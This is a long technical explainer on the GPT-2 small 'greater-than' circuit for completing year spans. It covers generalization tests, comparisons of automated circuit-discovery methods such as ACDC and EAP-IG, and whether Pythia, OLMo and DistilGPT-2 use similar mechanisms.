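Like the original search, the test covers only the components that carry the number. It can't show whether the answer depends on a component that responds to a word such as "ended", which is the same in both versions of the prompt. High recovery is good evidence that the number takes the same route to the answer as before, but it doesn't explain why the model uses that route for one sentence and not another.

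### Prompts that call for a larger number

The model favoured larger numbers on three prompts where they were appropriate, with a probability difference of at least 69% on each.

| Prompt | Recovery with the original circuit |
|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from \$ 17YY to \$ 17" | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

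Hanna and colleagues reported that the circuit's recovery was 89.5% on the original year prompts. The circuit therefore does about as well on prices as on the task they used to find it, and better on the "started" and "ended" prompt.

The price prompt is about the cost of goods, but its prices use the same tokens as years in the 1700s. The unusual space after the dollar sign presumably makes the tokenizer treat "17" as it does in a sentence about years. The researchers drew the goods from a list of 20, which includes "necklace", "painting", "lamp" and "plant".

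The rising sequence needed more components. Path patching showed that MLP 8 also relied on MLP 7, which relied on two heads outside the circuit, a7.h11 and a6.h1. Adding these three components raised recovery to 90.3%. If the full model scored 69% on this prompt, the original circuit would have scored about 47% and the larger one about 62%. We should expect some increase, because the researchers chose the extra components by studying this same prompt. The more informative result is that the model still used the whole original circuit.

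The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures. It reports recovery above 90% for both of the first two prompts, which conflicts with the 88.9% for prices. It also reports that the model did less well on the second prompt, with a probability difference of 75% compared with 90%. But the caption of the accompanying heatmaps gives a different second prompt, "The [noun] happened in 17YY. Some years later, it is now the year 17". The 75% may therefore belong to that sentence, perhaps left over from an earlier version of the experiment. The overall result doesn't change, but the price figures are less certain than their reported precision implies.

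### Prompts on which the model fails

GPT-2 small gave poor answers to three other prompts:

- **A falling sequence, "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16".** The next number should be below YY, but the model spread its probability roughly evenly on both sides of YY.
- **A sequence with an exact next term, "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17".** The answer is 05. The researchers varied the numbers and the size of the step, which was always more than one, but the model often answered YY+1.
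- **A comparison in words, "17YY is smaller than 17".** Any number above YY would do, but the model always answered YY.

The last failure is the most surprising because its prompt is the only one that states a comparison outright, and the circuit could have supplied a correct answer. Instead, the model repeats the number from the prompt. GPT-2 small may have learned to produce larger numbers in sentences about spans and ranges without connecting this to the word "smaller".

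Hanna and colleagues report that the model relied on an entirely different set of heads and MLPs for these prompts. They published heatmaps of the wrong answers but not the path patching results, so readers can't check which components the model used. Those results may also be hard to interpret, because path patching has little to measure when the model's predictions are spread evenly around YY. The prompt where the model consistently repeats YY would be the best one to examine further.

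### Larger numbers where smaller ones are right

On two other prompts, the model used the circuit when it shouldn't have. The first was "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17". Something that ended in 1732 must have started that year or earlier, but GPT-2 small favoured later years. The second was "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7". Years BC count down, so a siege that began in 732 BC ended in a year with a lower number. The model again favoured higher numbers, though less strongly.

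The original circuit accounted for more than 90% of this behaviour on both prompts. Patching gave further evidence that the circuit caused the errors. When the researchers gave its components 01 in place of the real number, the answers improved, because the components then made endings above 01 more likely, and many of those were below YY and therefore correct.

The first of these prompts swaps the two verbs in the "started" and "ended" prompt that the model handled well. The model uses the same route through the circuit and still assigns higher probability to larger numbers. One plausible reason is that writers usually give the start of an event before its end, so a model trained on ordinary text can do well by predicting a later second year. This result doesn't settle whether the circuit follows a rule or uses memorised answers, since either could be triggered by the wrong sentence.

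The BC prompt also has a tokenization problem. GPT-2 has single tokens for most three-digit numbers, so its training text would rarely have contained "7" followed by a separate "32". Hanna and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this. An unfamiliar split could partly explain why the preference for larger numbers was weaker on this prompt.

### What happens with random numbers

The model preferred larger numbers even when they were wrong, so the researchers tested it on prompts that gave no reason to prefer larger or smaller numbers. Each prompt was a sequence of four-digit numbers with the same first two digits and random last two digits. As in the other prompts, the sequence stopped after the first two digits of the next number.

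With only a few numbers in the sequence, GPT-2 small mostly continued with an ending above the last one. As the sequence grew longer, the share of smaller endings rose smoothly to 50% at 20 numbers, which is correct for random numbers because the next one is, on average, as likely to be below the last as above it. So the model has an initial bias toward rising numbers, which disappears only after many examples that don't fit.

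Hanna and colleagues found that the greater-than circuit was responsible for this preference too. They conclude that the circuit is active wherever the model shows greater-than behaviour, but do not explain why it becomes active in unsuitable contexts. The results with random sequences suggest that the model may favour a larger number almost by default after a four-digit number and the start of another. That would explain the results with reversed verbs and BC years without assuming that the model misunderstood either sentence.

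The falling sequence fits this idea only partly. Its five numbers removed the model's preference for larger endings but did not produce a preference for smaller ones. The researchers attribute the model's answers on this sequence to other components, so the circuit may have been inactive, or something else may have cancelled its effect.

### Why these tests say little about comparison in general

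Hanna and colleagues describe their tests as mainly qualitative, and they deliberately kept the format and possible answers of the original task. Every prompt includes a number whose first digits are followed by a two-digit token, and ends with the first digits of another number, which the model completes from the same hundred endings. An MLP that makes "33" through "99" more likely when it receives "32" will therefore do well on prompts about wars, prices and rising sequences, however it learned to do so.

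The results therefore show that the circuit doesn't depend on the words "lasted" and "year". They don't show that it could compare 9 with 12, or numbers written as words. They also don't show that it could pick the larger of two numbers in the prompt, which would require comparing two inputs instead of producing a suitable number after one. GPT-2 small may be too weak for such tasks. That would limit the circuit's range, and researchers would need a larger model to test it further.

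### Years and prices in a later study

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a different method to test the overlap between years and prices. They compared twelve tasks in GPT-2 small, including the year and price prompts, the Mary and John task, verb agreement and the recall of capital cities. The prices didn't all begin with 17, and one example includes "\$ 1165 to \$ 11".

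The method uses gradients, which describe how the error on a task would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. It has four steps:

1. Take 100 examples of each task and write five paraphrases of each example.
2. Compute the gradient for each paraphrase and average the five, so that effects of the wording tend to cancel out.
3. For the attention heads and the MLP of each layer, find the few directions that account for most of the variation in these averages.
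4. Compare the directions between tasks. If two tasks depend on the same weights in the same way, their directions should overlap.

The year and price tasks formed a group separate from the other ten. This result depends less on one template because the paraphrases include wordings such as "Beginning in the year" and "That lamp sells from". However, every paraphrase still ends with the first two digits of the answer.

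Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two tasks use the same computation. That is likely, given that Hanna and colleagues' circuit works on both, but the grouping alone is weaker evidence than it seems. These were the only two of the twelve tasks with numbers as answers, and the researchers scored both by adding up the probabilities of valid endings. Two tasks with the same answers and the same kind of score could have similar gradients even if the model solved them differently. A useful control would be a task in which the model repeats a two-digit number, since it has the same possible answers but needs no comparison.

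They also looked for components specific to the two number tasks and identified two heads, a9.h1 and a10.h7. They tested these heads by keeping only the part of the residual stream in the directions linked to them and measuring how much the logits then favoured the correct answer. The gain was 0.32 for years and 0.40 for prices. Nine general-purpose heads in layers 0 to 2 produced larger gains, 0.99 and 0.86, but they also helped on all the other tasks. One of the nine, a0.h1, is part of Hanna and colleagues' extended circuit. Years and prices therefore share early processing with many tasks unrelated to numbers.

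The two later heads matter for comparing numbers, but they don't seem to be used only for that. Zhang and colleagues describe them as a narrow circuit for comparing numbers, with no notable effect on the other ten tasks, but their results table shows a statistically significant negative effect on four of those tasks. The effect on the Mary and John task, at −0.50, is larger than either of the gains. Head a10.h7 isn't in Hanna and colleagues' circuit, while a9.h1 has the largest direct effect on the year predictions.

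### Days, months and counting

Head a9.h1 had already appeared in a study of a task that involves no comparison. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied how the model completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". They applied the logit lens to every head and looked only at the seven days. a9.h1 was the only head that raised the correct next day above all the others for every starting day.

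The same head did this for months with at most one error in twelve. For numbers, the researchers used a much reduced model in which a9.h1 attended only to the number in the prompt. It gave the right next number for 83 of the numbers from 1 to 100, although the full model did badly on the same prompts. So a9.h1 can produce the next number, but the rest of GPT-2 small doesn't always use its output well.

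Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) then studied longer sequences in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*. Their prompts mixed the sequence with other words, as in "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March", and the model had to supply the next month. Other prompts used the numerals 1 to 12 or the same numbers written as words. For each kind of sequence, the researchers removed components from the circuit one at a time and measured the drop in the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the last item shown.

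Removing a9.h1 lowered the score by 35% for numerals, 28% for number words and 43% for months. Removing MLP 9, which is also in the greater-than circuit, lowered it by more than 90%. The logit lens showed that, for most prompts, the right answer became the model's top prediction only after MLP 9. Lan and colleagues therefore attribute the move from one item to the next mostly to MLP 9, and suggest that a9.h1 may strengthen the answer or serve as a backup.

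Several other components also appear in more than one of these studies:

| Component | Year prompts | Next day | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0.h1 | part of the extended circuit | not reported | removal lowers the score by 44% to 79% |
| a6.h9 and a7.h10 | raise the start year | raise the current day | not reported |
| a7.h11 | needed only for the rising sequence | not reported | removal lowers the score by 42% to 45% |
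| a9.h1 | informs MLP 9 and affects the answer directly | raises the next day | removal lowers the score by 28% to 43% |
| MLP 9 | raises later years | lowers the current day relative to the next | makes the next item the leading prediction |

The table helps explain why the rising sequence needed a larger circuit. Lan and colleagues found that a7.h11 attends from the end of the prompt to the most recent items of a sequence, and they think it passes on information about them. A span of years has no earlier items to track, so this head would be less useful there.

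The components in the last three columns also do similar things. In the day task, a6.h9 and a7.h10 copy "Monday" to the end of the prompt, and MLP 9 then shifts the prediction from Monday towards Tuesday. In the year task, the heads copy the start year, and the MLPs shift the prediction to the years after it. The shift goes further in the year task, because a war that began in 1732 can end in any of dozens of years, while the day task has one right answer. MLPs 10 and 11, which also make later years more likely, may account for the rest of the range, but neither study of sequences tested this.

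The overlap is only partial. Lan and colleagues' sequence circuits also depend on a4.h4, a head that detects neighbouring items of a sequence and is not part of the greater-than circuit. Lan and colleagues also kept only prompts on which the model strongly favoured the right answer, so their results apply to sequences that are easy for the model.

### Does a9.h1 produce successors in the year task too?

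In *Successor Heads*, Gould and colleagues gave a precise test for heads like a9.h1. They run a token such as "Monday" through only the embedding, MLP 0 and the head, then apply the output matrix. The head passes for that token if the next item gets a higher logit than every other item of the same kind. A successor head passes for more than half of the tokens in a set of numbers, days, months and letters. On a similar test, Lan and colleagues gave a9.h1 a score of 87.37 for numerals from 1 to 97, almost the same range as the start years in the greater-than task.

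This doesn't fit well with the description of the circuit's heads as all marking the start year. If a9.h1 works on years as it does on other numbers, it should raise "33" after 1732, not "32". The heatmaps Hanna and colleagues published as examples are of two other heads, so they don't show which one a9.h1 raises.

Successor behaviour would explain why a9.h1 was the only head in the original search with a strong direct effect on the logits. A head that raises the logit of "33" after 1732 directly favours a valid ending and increases cutoff sharpness, while one that raises "32" can help only through the MLPs. Successor behaviour could also explain why the model tends to answer YY+1 in sequences with a larger step, although Hanna and colleagues attribute those answers to components outside the circuit.

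In the year prompts, several early MLPs and heads have added to the vector at the start year's position by the time a9.h1 reads it, whereas the successor test uses only MLP 0. These additions could change the head's output. Applying the logit lens to a9.h1 alone on the original year prompts would show whether its diagonal lies at the start year or one year later.

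## Do other circuit-finding methods recover the same circuit?

Automated methods also find small circuits for the greater-than task, some with fewer than a hundred connections. It is less clear whether these match the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found by hand. Few studies have compared them directly, and papers that use the name "greater-than" don't always test the same behaviour.

### Why this task became a standard test

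New circuit-finding methods need to be tested on behaviours whose circuits are already known, and there are few of those. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) lists four that researchers had worked out by hand: the Mary and John task, greater-than, the completion of Python documentation, and induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen before. Greater-than is also convenient because its prompts come from a template and its answers are easy to score.

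Khadka divides circuit discovery into three steps: choosing a behaviour and a score, defining the model's graph, and removing the parts that the behaviour doesn't need. Automated methods do only the last step. They don't show what each component does, so a method could keep all the right connections without revealing that MLP 10 favours later years.

The usual graph of GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: the heads, the MLPs, the token input and the logits. Each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, which gives 32,491 possible connections. Any subset of these connections is a candidate circuit, so there are far too many candidates to test one by one.

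### Removing connections one at a time

Conmy and colleagues, who rebuilt the hand-found circuit in 2023, did so to test a method called ACDC (automatic circuit discovery). It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the logits:

1. Replace what one connection carries with its value from an altered prompt.
2. Measure how much the model's output changes.
3. If the change is below a chosen threshold, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
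4. Move on to the next connection.

This is close to the hand search, but it uses a fixed threshold for which effects count as strong. A lower threshold keeps more connections and so gives a larger circuit. The result also depends on the order in which ACDC tests connections. If two connections carry the same information, ACDC may remove the first because the second can replace it, and then has to keep the second.

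In their abstract, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC recovered all five types of component in the greater-than circuit. Each type can include several heads, so ACDC may not have found every head. They also report that ACDC selected 68 of 32,000 connections and that earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, but the abstract doesn't state which task this was for. If it was greater-than, ACDC kept only about a quarter of the 262 connections in the rebuilt circuit.

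Khadka later reran ACDC on this task and got a circuit of 84 connections, so 68 is at least a plausible size. The search took 4,383 runs of the model. That is fewer than one per connection in the model, probably because a component with no outgoing connections left can't affect the answer, so its incoming connections don't need to be tested.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, avoids testing connections separately. It uses the gradient of the score with respect to each component's input. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated effect is

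$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the normal prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on the altered prompt, $x_v$ is the input of $v$, and $L$ is the score. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate all 32,491 effects. The researcher then keeps the connections with the largest estimates.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the two prompts, which is often untrue. If the score barely responds to small changes around the normal prompt but drops after a large one, the method gives an important connection a value near zero.

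In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed a version with integrated gradients, known as EAP-IG. Michael Hanna had also led the greater-than study. EAP-IG moves the input from the altered prompt to the normal one in several steps and averages the gradients along the way:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\,x' + \frac{k}{m}(x-x')}$$

The normal input is $x$, the altered input is $x'$, and $m$ is the number of steps, which Khadka set to five. With EAP-IG scores, 100 connections were enough for a faithful greater-than circuit, while the Mary and John task needed 1,000. The scores correlate only weakly with the connections' true effects, but this seems to matter less when a few connections account for most of the behaviour. All the EAP-IG circuits in Khadka's comparison have round sizes such as 100, 700 and 1,000, which suggests that Khadka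 tested a fixed list of sizes. Fewer than 100 connections might therefore also have been enough for greater-than.

### Learning which connections to keep

Edge pruning, introduced by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues in 2024, searches for a circuit by training a weight between 0 and 1 for each connection. The weight mixes the connection's normal value with its value from the altered prompt. Training adjusts all the weights together, keeping the predictions close to the full model's while pushing as many weights as possible to zero. At the end, each connection is either kept or removed. Because the weights change together, the method can take account of connections that substitute for one another.

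Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use a similar approach but replace the altered prompt with random noise during training. In the version for whole attention heads, a head's output $h_i$ becomes

$$\hat h_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

The noise $\epsilon_i$ has the same average and variance as the head's usual output. If the model still performs well with a lot of noise in a head, $\lambda_i$ falls and the head drops out of the circuit. Researchers therefore don't have to design altered prompts for training, although Bian and colleagues still used start years ending in 01 to evaluate the results.

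When they selected connections, their circuits did better on the year task than those from ACDC and edge attribution patching. Even very sparse circuits kept a probability difference above 50% and a KL divergence below 0.15. The hand-found circuit that Conmy and colleagues rebuilt scored 72% and 0.078, but the set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough. A probability difference of 50% would still be a large drop from the full model's roughly 82%.

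The method did less well at selecting whole heads. It matched ACDC only when the circuit had more than about 70 nodes and did worse with fewer, and the hand-found circuit has far fewer than 70.

### How small are the circuits now?

Khadka's own method trains a single procedure to find circuits for many tasks, whereas the other methods start over for each task. The procedure begins with the 3,000 connections that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it removes up to 30 connections, or all the remaining connections out of one component. Training rewards smaller circuits and penalizes faithfulness below a target. The training tasks were of three kinds, one of which was greater-than in four wordings. The results below come from 20 pairs of prompts per wording.

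| Method | Connections kept | Share of the graph | Faithfulness | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 84 | 0.26% | 0.94 | 4,383 |
| EAP-IG | 100 | 0.31% | 0.93 | none after scoring |
| Khadka's learned procedure | 464 | 1.4% | 0.98 | 2,529 |

The learned procedure's circuit is the most faithful, but it is more than four times as large as the others, and training the procedure took about 600,000 runs. Khadka acknowledges that the procedure beats neither of the older methods on size and compute together, and presents it as evidence that a search procedure can transfer from one task to another.

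In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address a different problem. A circuit can change when researchers swap a few prompts. They start with 100 prompts and delete each with 99% probability, leaving one on average. They run EAP-IG on what remains, repeat this 1,000 times, and keep only the connections they are confident appear in more than 90% of runs. A connection therefore survives only if EAP-IG selects it for nearly every prompt.

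This comes with a mathematical guarantee. If $p$ is the probability of deletion and $\tau$ is the required share of runs, the selection stays the same after any $r$ changes to the prompt set, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.90$, $r$ is 50. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. It covers only stability, so a stable set of connections could still be the wrong one.

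For the greater-than task, certified circuits contained 1.0% of the graph's connections, or about 325, compared with 4.0% for ordinary EAP-IG. Both kinds of circuit got every answer right. When the researchers added distracting text to the prompts, 0.8% was enough.

Another way to get a smaller circuit is to change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained GPT-2 small further with a penalty on the number of links through which one token attends to another. The new model used 0.22% of these links and predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original. Across all the study's models and tasks, including greater-than, reproducing 90% of a model's preference for correct answers took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links in the sparse models than in the originals. These links run between tokens,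 so their number can't be compared with the 84 or 100 connections between components in the table.

### Do the circuits contain the same parts?

Bian and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They treated the heads in the hand-found circuit as correct, then counted how many of those heads each method selected and how many others it selected. Their method, IBCircuit, did worse than ACDC on the year task but better on the Mary and John task. They suggest that the year task is harder for IBCircuit because it has many correct answers.

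The comparison is coarse because it increases the circuit's size in steps of 10% of the nodes, which is about 14 heads if only heads count. So even the smallest circuit is larger than the hand-found set. A finer test would compare the seven or ten heads that each method ranks highest.

Khadka also checked circuits against components that earlier researchers had identified, but published these counts only for tasks outside the training set, so there are none for greater-than. In another comparison, which does cover greater-than, between 30% and 50% of the connections chosen by the learned procedure were missing from an equally large circuit made of the connections with the highest EAP-IG scores. For greater-than, that is roughly 140 to 230 of the 464 connections. Removing them lowered faithfulness, so they contributed to the circuit's performance. Two methods can therefore choose noticeably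 different connections for the same behaviour in the same model.

Draye and colleagues compared the ordinary GPT-2 small with their sparse version. On both the Mary and John task and the greater-than task, the most important heads in the two models overlapped by about 40% to 50%. The comparison can't show whether the hand-found circuit correctly describes the original model, because the extra training changed the weights. But it shows that a model can keep doing the task after some of its computation has moved to other heads.

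### One name for several tasks

The studies also differ in what they ask the model to do.

| Study | Example | Altered input | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | "from the year 1732 to the year 17" | start year ending in 01 | probability of later years minus the rest |
| Bian and colleagues | "from the year 1741 to the year 17" | start year ending in 01 | the same, and KL divergence |
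| Draye and colleagues | "from the year 1363 to 13" | 1301 | share of the preference for later years |
| Khadka | "from 1812 to 18" | a low start year | KL divergence, rescaled |
| Anani and colleagues | "from the year 1799 to the year" | a start year that suits the wrong answer | whether the top token is exactly right |

The first four are close variants, but the last is a different task. For the prompt with 1799, Anani and colleagues count 1800 as correct and 1840 as wrong, although a war that began in 1799 could have ended in either year. The model has to name the next year, which is closer to what successor heads do than to a greater-than comparison.

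The example also crosses into a new century, which is why Hanna and colleagues left 1799 out of their start years. The model has to produce the whole year instead of completing a "17" already in the prompt. The altered prompt makes 1840 the natural answer, so its start year is presumably 1839. If so, the century changes along with the last two digits, and the search will pick up components that carry information about the century. The original search couldn't find these because its normal and altered prompts always shared a century.

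This helps explain why EAP-IG found a circuit of about 1,300 connections in Anani and colleagues' study but only 100 in Khadka's. The studies also used different rules for choosing a size. Anani and colleagues chose the circuit with the highest accuracy, while Khadka's only had to reach a faithfulness of 0.9.

Khadka's faithfulness score is

$$f = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}}{\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}}$$

where KL is the divergence between the predictions of the circuit and the full model, and $\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence when every connection carries altered input. A score of 0.94 on this scale doesn't mean that the circuit keeps 94% of the probability difference. Suppose a circuit moved all the probability on valid years after 1732 to the single ending 99. The probability difference would stay the same, but the KL divergence would rise sharply. Exact accuracy is less sensitive than either,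 because it changes only when a different token becomes the most probable.

### Is the hand-found circuit the right answer?

Automated circuits are worth checking against hand-found ones, since a circuit may score well only because the method that found it was designed to maximise that score. Khadka points out that people found the earlier circuits without trying to maximise it, so agreement with those circuits is independent evidence that an automated method has found the real mechanism.

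But disagreement is harder to interpret, because the hand search may have missed components that matter, such as a10.h7, the head that Zhang and colleagues linked to both years and prices. An automated method that selected this head would score lower, even if the head does help. Papers also differ on which heads they count as correct.

There may also be more than one correct circuit for a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five Pythia models, using a task where the model copies the next token of an earlier sequence. The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and ran ACDC three times for each condition, producing 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by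 most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

They found much the same with subject-verb agreement. They also built small models that did use two mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference. They did not test year spans, so the greater-than circuit could be more clearly defined than these. Still, their results are a good reason not to treat every difference from the hand-found circuit as an error. The better test is whether each circuit still works on the prompts used to find the other.

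Faithfulness scores depend on how researchers run the test, so they can't simply replace the comparison with a known circuit. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that keeps only the selected connections. The original greater-than test was closer to this stricter test, because it altered the connections outside the circuit.

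In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi and colleagues propose more formal, statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on that circuit alone, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. The original tests of the greater-than circuit provide evidence on the first two questions but not the third. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

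Researchers who agree on a circuit's components could still disagree about what each one does. Haklay and colleagues had their AI system explain the components of six published circuits, including the greater-than circuit. A second model matched each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original papers. The system did fairly well, but the researchers warn that published explanations can be incomplete or subjective. For instance, a head in one Pythia circuit was labelled as attending to the previous token, but it gave that token the most attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts.

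The greater-than circuit is an especially weak test of this kind because it has only two descriptions to choose from, one for the heads and one for the MLPs, so random matching would be right about half the time. The scoring could also mark a correct explanation as wrong. If the AI system reported that MLP 8 raises the start year, as the heads do, the second model would probably match this to the description of the heads.

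## Do other language models compare years and numbers in the same way?

Several other language models complete the year prompts about as reliably as GPT-2 small. In Pythia 1B, the prediction depends heavily on a few attention heads that attend to the start year, but in OLMo 1B and OLMoE, removing such heads harms the prediction much less. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses an attention head and MLP neurons in a similar way when it picks the larger of two numbers.

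### Removing the heads that read the start year

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ran the year task on three models from different training projects. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of its 64 expert MLPs and so uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token.

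The 500 prompts follow the original template, with centuries from 14 to 18 and start years ending in 02 to 88. In all three models, the most probable next token was a valid end year for 99.6% of prompts. Xu then tested which heads this depends on:

1. Measure how much each head attends from the end position to the YY position, compared with other positions, and pick the top five.
2. Replace the output of each of the five heads with its average over the prompts. The heads still add something typical, but nothing specific to the start year.
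3. Count how often the top answer is still valid, and measure the margin, which is the average logit of the later years minus that of the earlier ones.

Removing any five heads might harm a model, so as a control Xu removed five other heads, drawn at random from the same layers, and repeated this ten times.

| Model | Change in valid top answers, five chosen heads | Same, five random heads | Margin before | Change in margin, chosen heads |
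|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −68.6 points | 0.0 | 4.3 | not given |
| OLMo 1B | −0.6 points | 0.0 | 5.0 | −1.98 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −4.6 points | 0.0 | 4.8 | −2.33 |

The random heads had almost no effect, so the large drop in Pythia comes from the chosen heads. Pythia's remaining score of 31% is about what a model would get by always answering 29, which is valid for 27 of the 87 start years. The five heads may therefore carry nearly all of Pythia's information about the start year.

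OLMo's drop of 0.6 points is only three prompts out of 500, but its margin fell by about 40%, and OLMoE's fell by almost half. So these heads contribute in both models, even though the top answer rarely changes. Other heads probably supply the start year as well.

The count of valid top answers can't confirm this, because a model that always answered 89 would score 100%. That seems unlikely here, since the removed heads still pass on an average signal rather than a late year, but a heatmap of the answers would show whether it happens.

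### What a search for heads can miss

Xu's method covers only attention heads. In GPT-2 small, the heads mostly deliver the start year, and MLPs 8 to 11 turn it into a preference for later years. The three models could all compute this preference in the same way and still give very different results in Xu's test. They could also differ most in their MLPs, which Xu didn't remove.

The method also picks heads by attention alone, so it can select a head that passes on little information about the start year and miss one that receives the year through another position. The choice of five heads is arbitrary. A model that spreads the computation over ten heads will look more robust than one that uses four, even if the ten heads do the same thing.

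Xu found a possible indirect route in OLMoE. Removing eight heads that attend to the previous token lowered the score by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 points for removing the five heads that read the start year. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models build on previous-token heads to perform tasks like this. The evidence for the year task is weak because the difference in score is seven prompts, the groups have different sizes, and removing the five heads had a larger effect on the margin (−2.33 compared with −2.21).

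### Pythia models of different sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the year task through training in a single family of models, Pythia, at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 200 prompts from the original generator and the same 01 prompts as altered input. For the models up to 2.8 billion parameters, they also ran EAP-IG at each saved stage of training and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

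All but the smallest model reached about the same final performance. Models with 160 million parameters or more also learned the task at roughly the same rate. They learned it after a few billion of the 300 billion training tokens.

Successor heads and induction heads, two kinds of attention head, appeared at about the same time. Successor heads, such as a9.h1 in GPT-2 small, make the next item in a sequence more likely. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. Most models developed induction heads soon after two billion tokens of training, and the greater-than behaviour came immediately afterwards.

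An induction head would be useful here because the template repeats the century. At the second "17", it would attend to the "32" that followed the first "17" and raise the score for "32". Most of the heads in GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit appear to do this. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) lists five induction heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task: a5.h1, a5.h5, a6.h9, a7.h2 and a7.h10. Four of these are also among the seven heads in the greater-than circuit.

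This may explain how the circuit's heads find the start year, a question Hanna and colleagues left open. It could also explain why previous-token heads matter in OLMoE, because an induction head usually relies on an earlier head to record which token came before each position. A simple test would be to change the first "17" to another century and see whether the heads still attend to the "32".

The timing alone doesn't show that these heads cause the behaviour, since many abilities develop early in training. Tigges and colleagues did use path patching to check that both kinds of head belong to Pythia's circuits. But the successor heads' combined score later fell while performance on the task did not. The researchers suggest that by then, fewer heads may have had a larger effect. MLPs could also have taken over part of the computation, but the study didn't track what individual MLPs do.

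Tigges and colleagues conclude that circuits found in small models can be informative about larger ones, whereas Xu concludes that each model needs its own search. These results are compatible because the Pythia models share an architecture and training data, while Xu's three models differ in one or both. Tigges and colleagues also looked for the same kinds of head, which can recur even when the individual heads and their importance change. Their most detailed evidence that the algorithm stays the same comes from the Mary and John task, so it is less certain that the algorithm stays the same for the year task.

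### What survives in DistilGPT-2

DistilGPT-2 has six layers, while GPT-2 small has twelve. Its developers trained it partly to reproduce GPT-2's output probabilities, a procedure called distillation. Faumi and Sumanathilaka gave both models 1,000 year prompts and measured the total probability of valid end years. This total was 0.855 for GPT-2 and 0.750 for DistilGPT-2, which is the reported 87.7% of GPT-2's value.

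The 87.7% figure measures how well DistilGPT-2 does the task. The model could get the same score using a completely different mechanism, so the figure doesn't show how much of the circuit survived.

The evidence about the mechanism comes mainly from one head, a4.h1 in DistilGPT-2, whose attention closely resembles that of a9.h1 in GPT-2. Their attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945 across prompts. Both heads also make large direct contributions to valid years. But two heads with similar attention may still copy different information, and the researchers didn't patch a4.h1 to test its effect. In four of five example prompts, both heads gave the start year less than a quarter of their attention.

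They patched two heads, a0.h1 and a1.h5, that they describe as encoding the year. Restoring either one after corrupting the start year recovered about half of the lost performance in DistilGPT-2, and slightly more in GPT-2. This is causal evidence that both models use early heads for the task.

However, the study describes the original circuit incorrectly. It lists six heads, two in layers 0 and 1 and four in layers 9 to 11, and attributes the comparison to the later heads. Hanna and colleagues found seven heads, of which only a9.h1 is in layer 9 or later, and the comparison takes place mostly in the MLPs. Their extended circuit includes a0.h1, but they did not trace a1.h5.

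### Did a9.h1 move, or did the developers copy it?

DistilGPT-2's a4.h1 may match GPT-2's a9.h1 because it began as a copy of that head. DistilGPT-2's developers set its starting weights by copying every other layer of GPT-2, so this would be the case if layer 4 came from GPT-2's layer 9. That would be a simpler explanation than the active remapping Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe, in which a late mechanism moved into an earlier layer of the smaller model.

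The study doesn't list the copied layers. Strict alternation could start at layer 0 or layer 1, and the developers could also have spread the six layers evenly from the first to the last. Each option would have given DistilGPT-2 different parts of the greater-than circuit:

| GPT-2 layers copied | Origin of DistilGPT-2's layer 4 | Circuit heads included | Circuit MLPs included |
|---|---|---|---|
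| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | layer 8 | a6.h9, a8.h8, a8.h11 | 8 and 10 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | layer 9 | a5.h1, a5.h5, a7.h10, a9.h1 | 9 and 11 |
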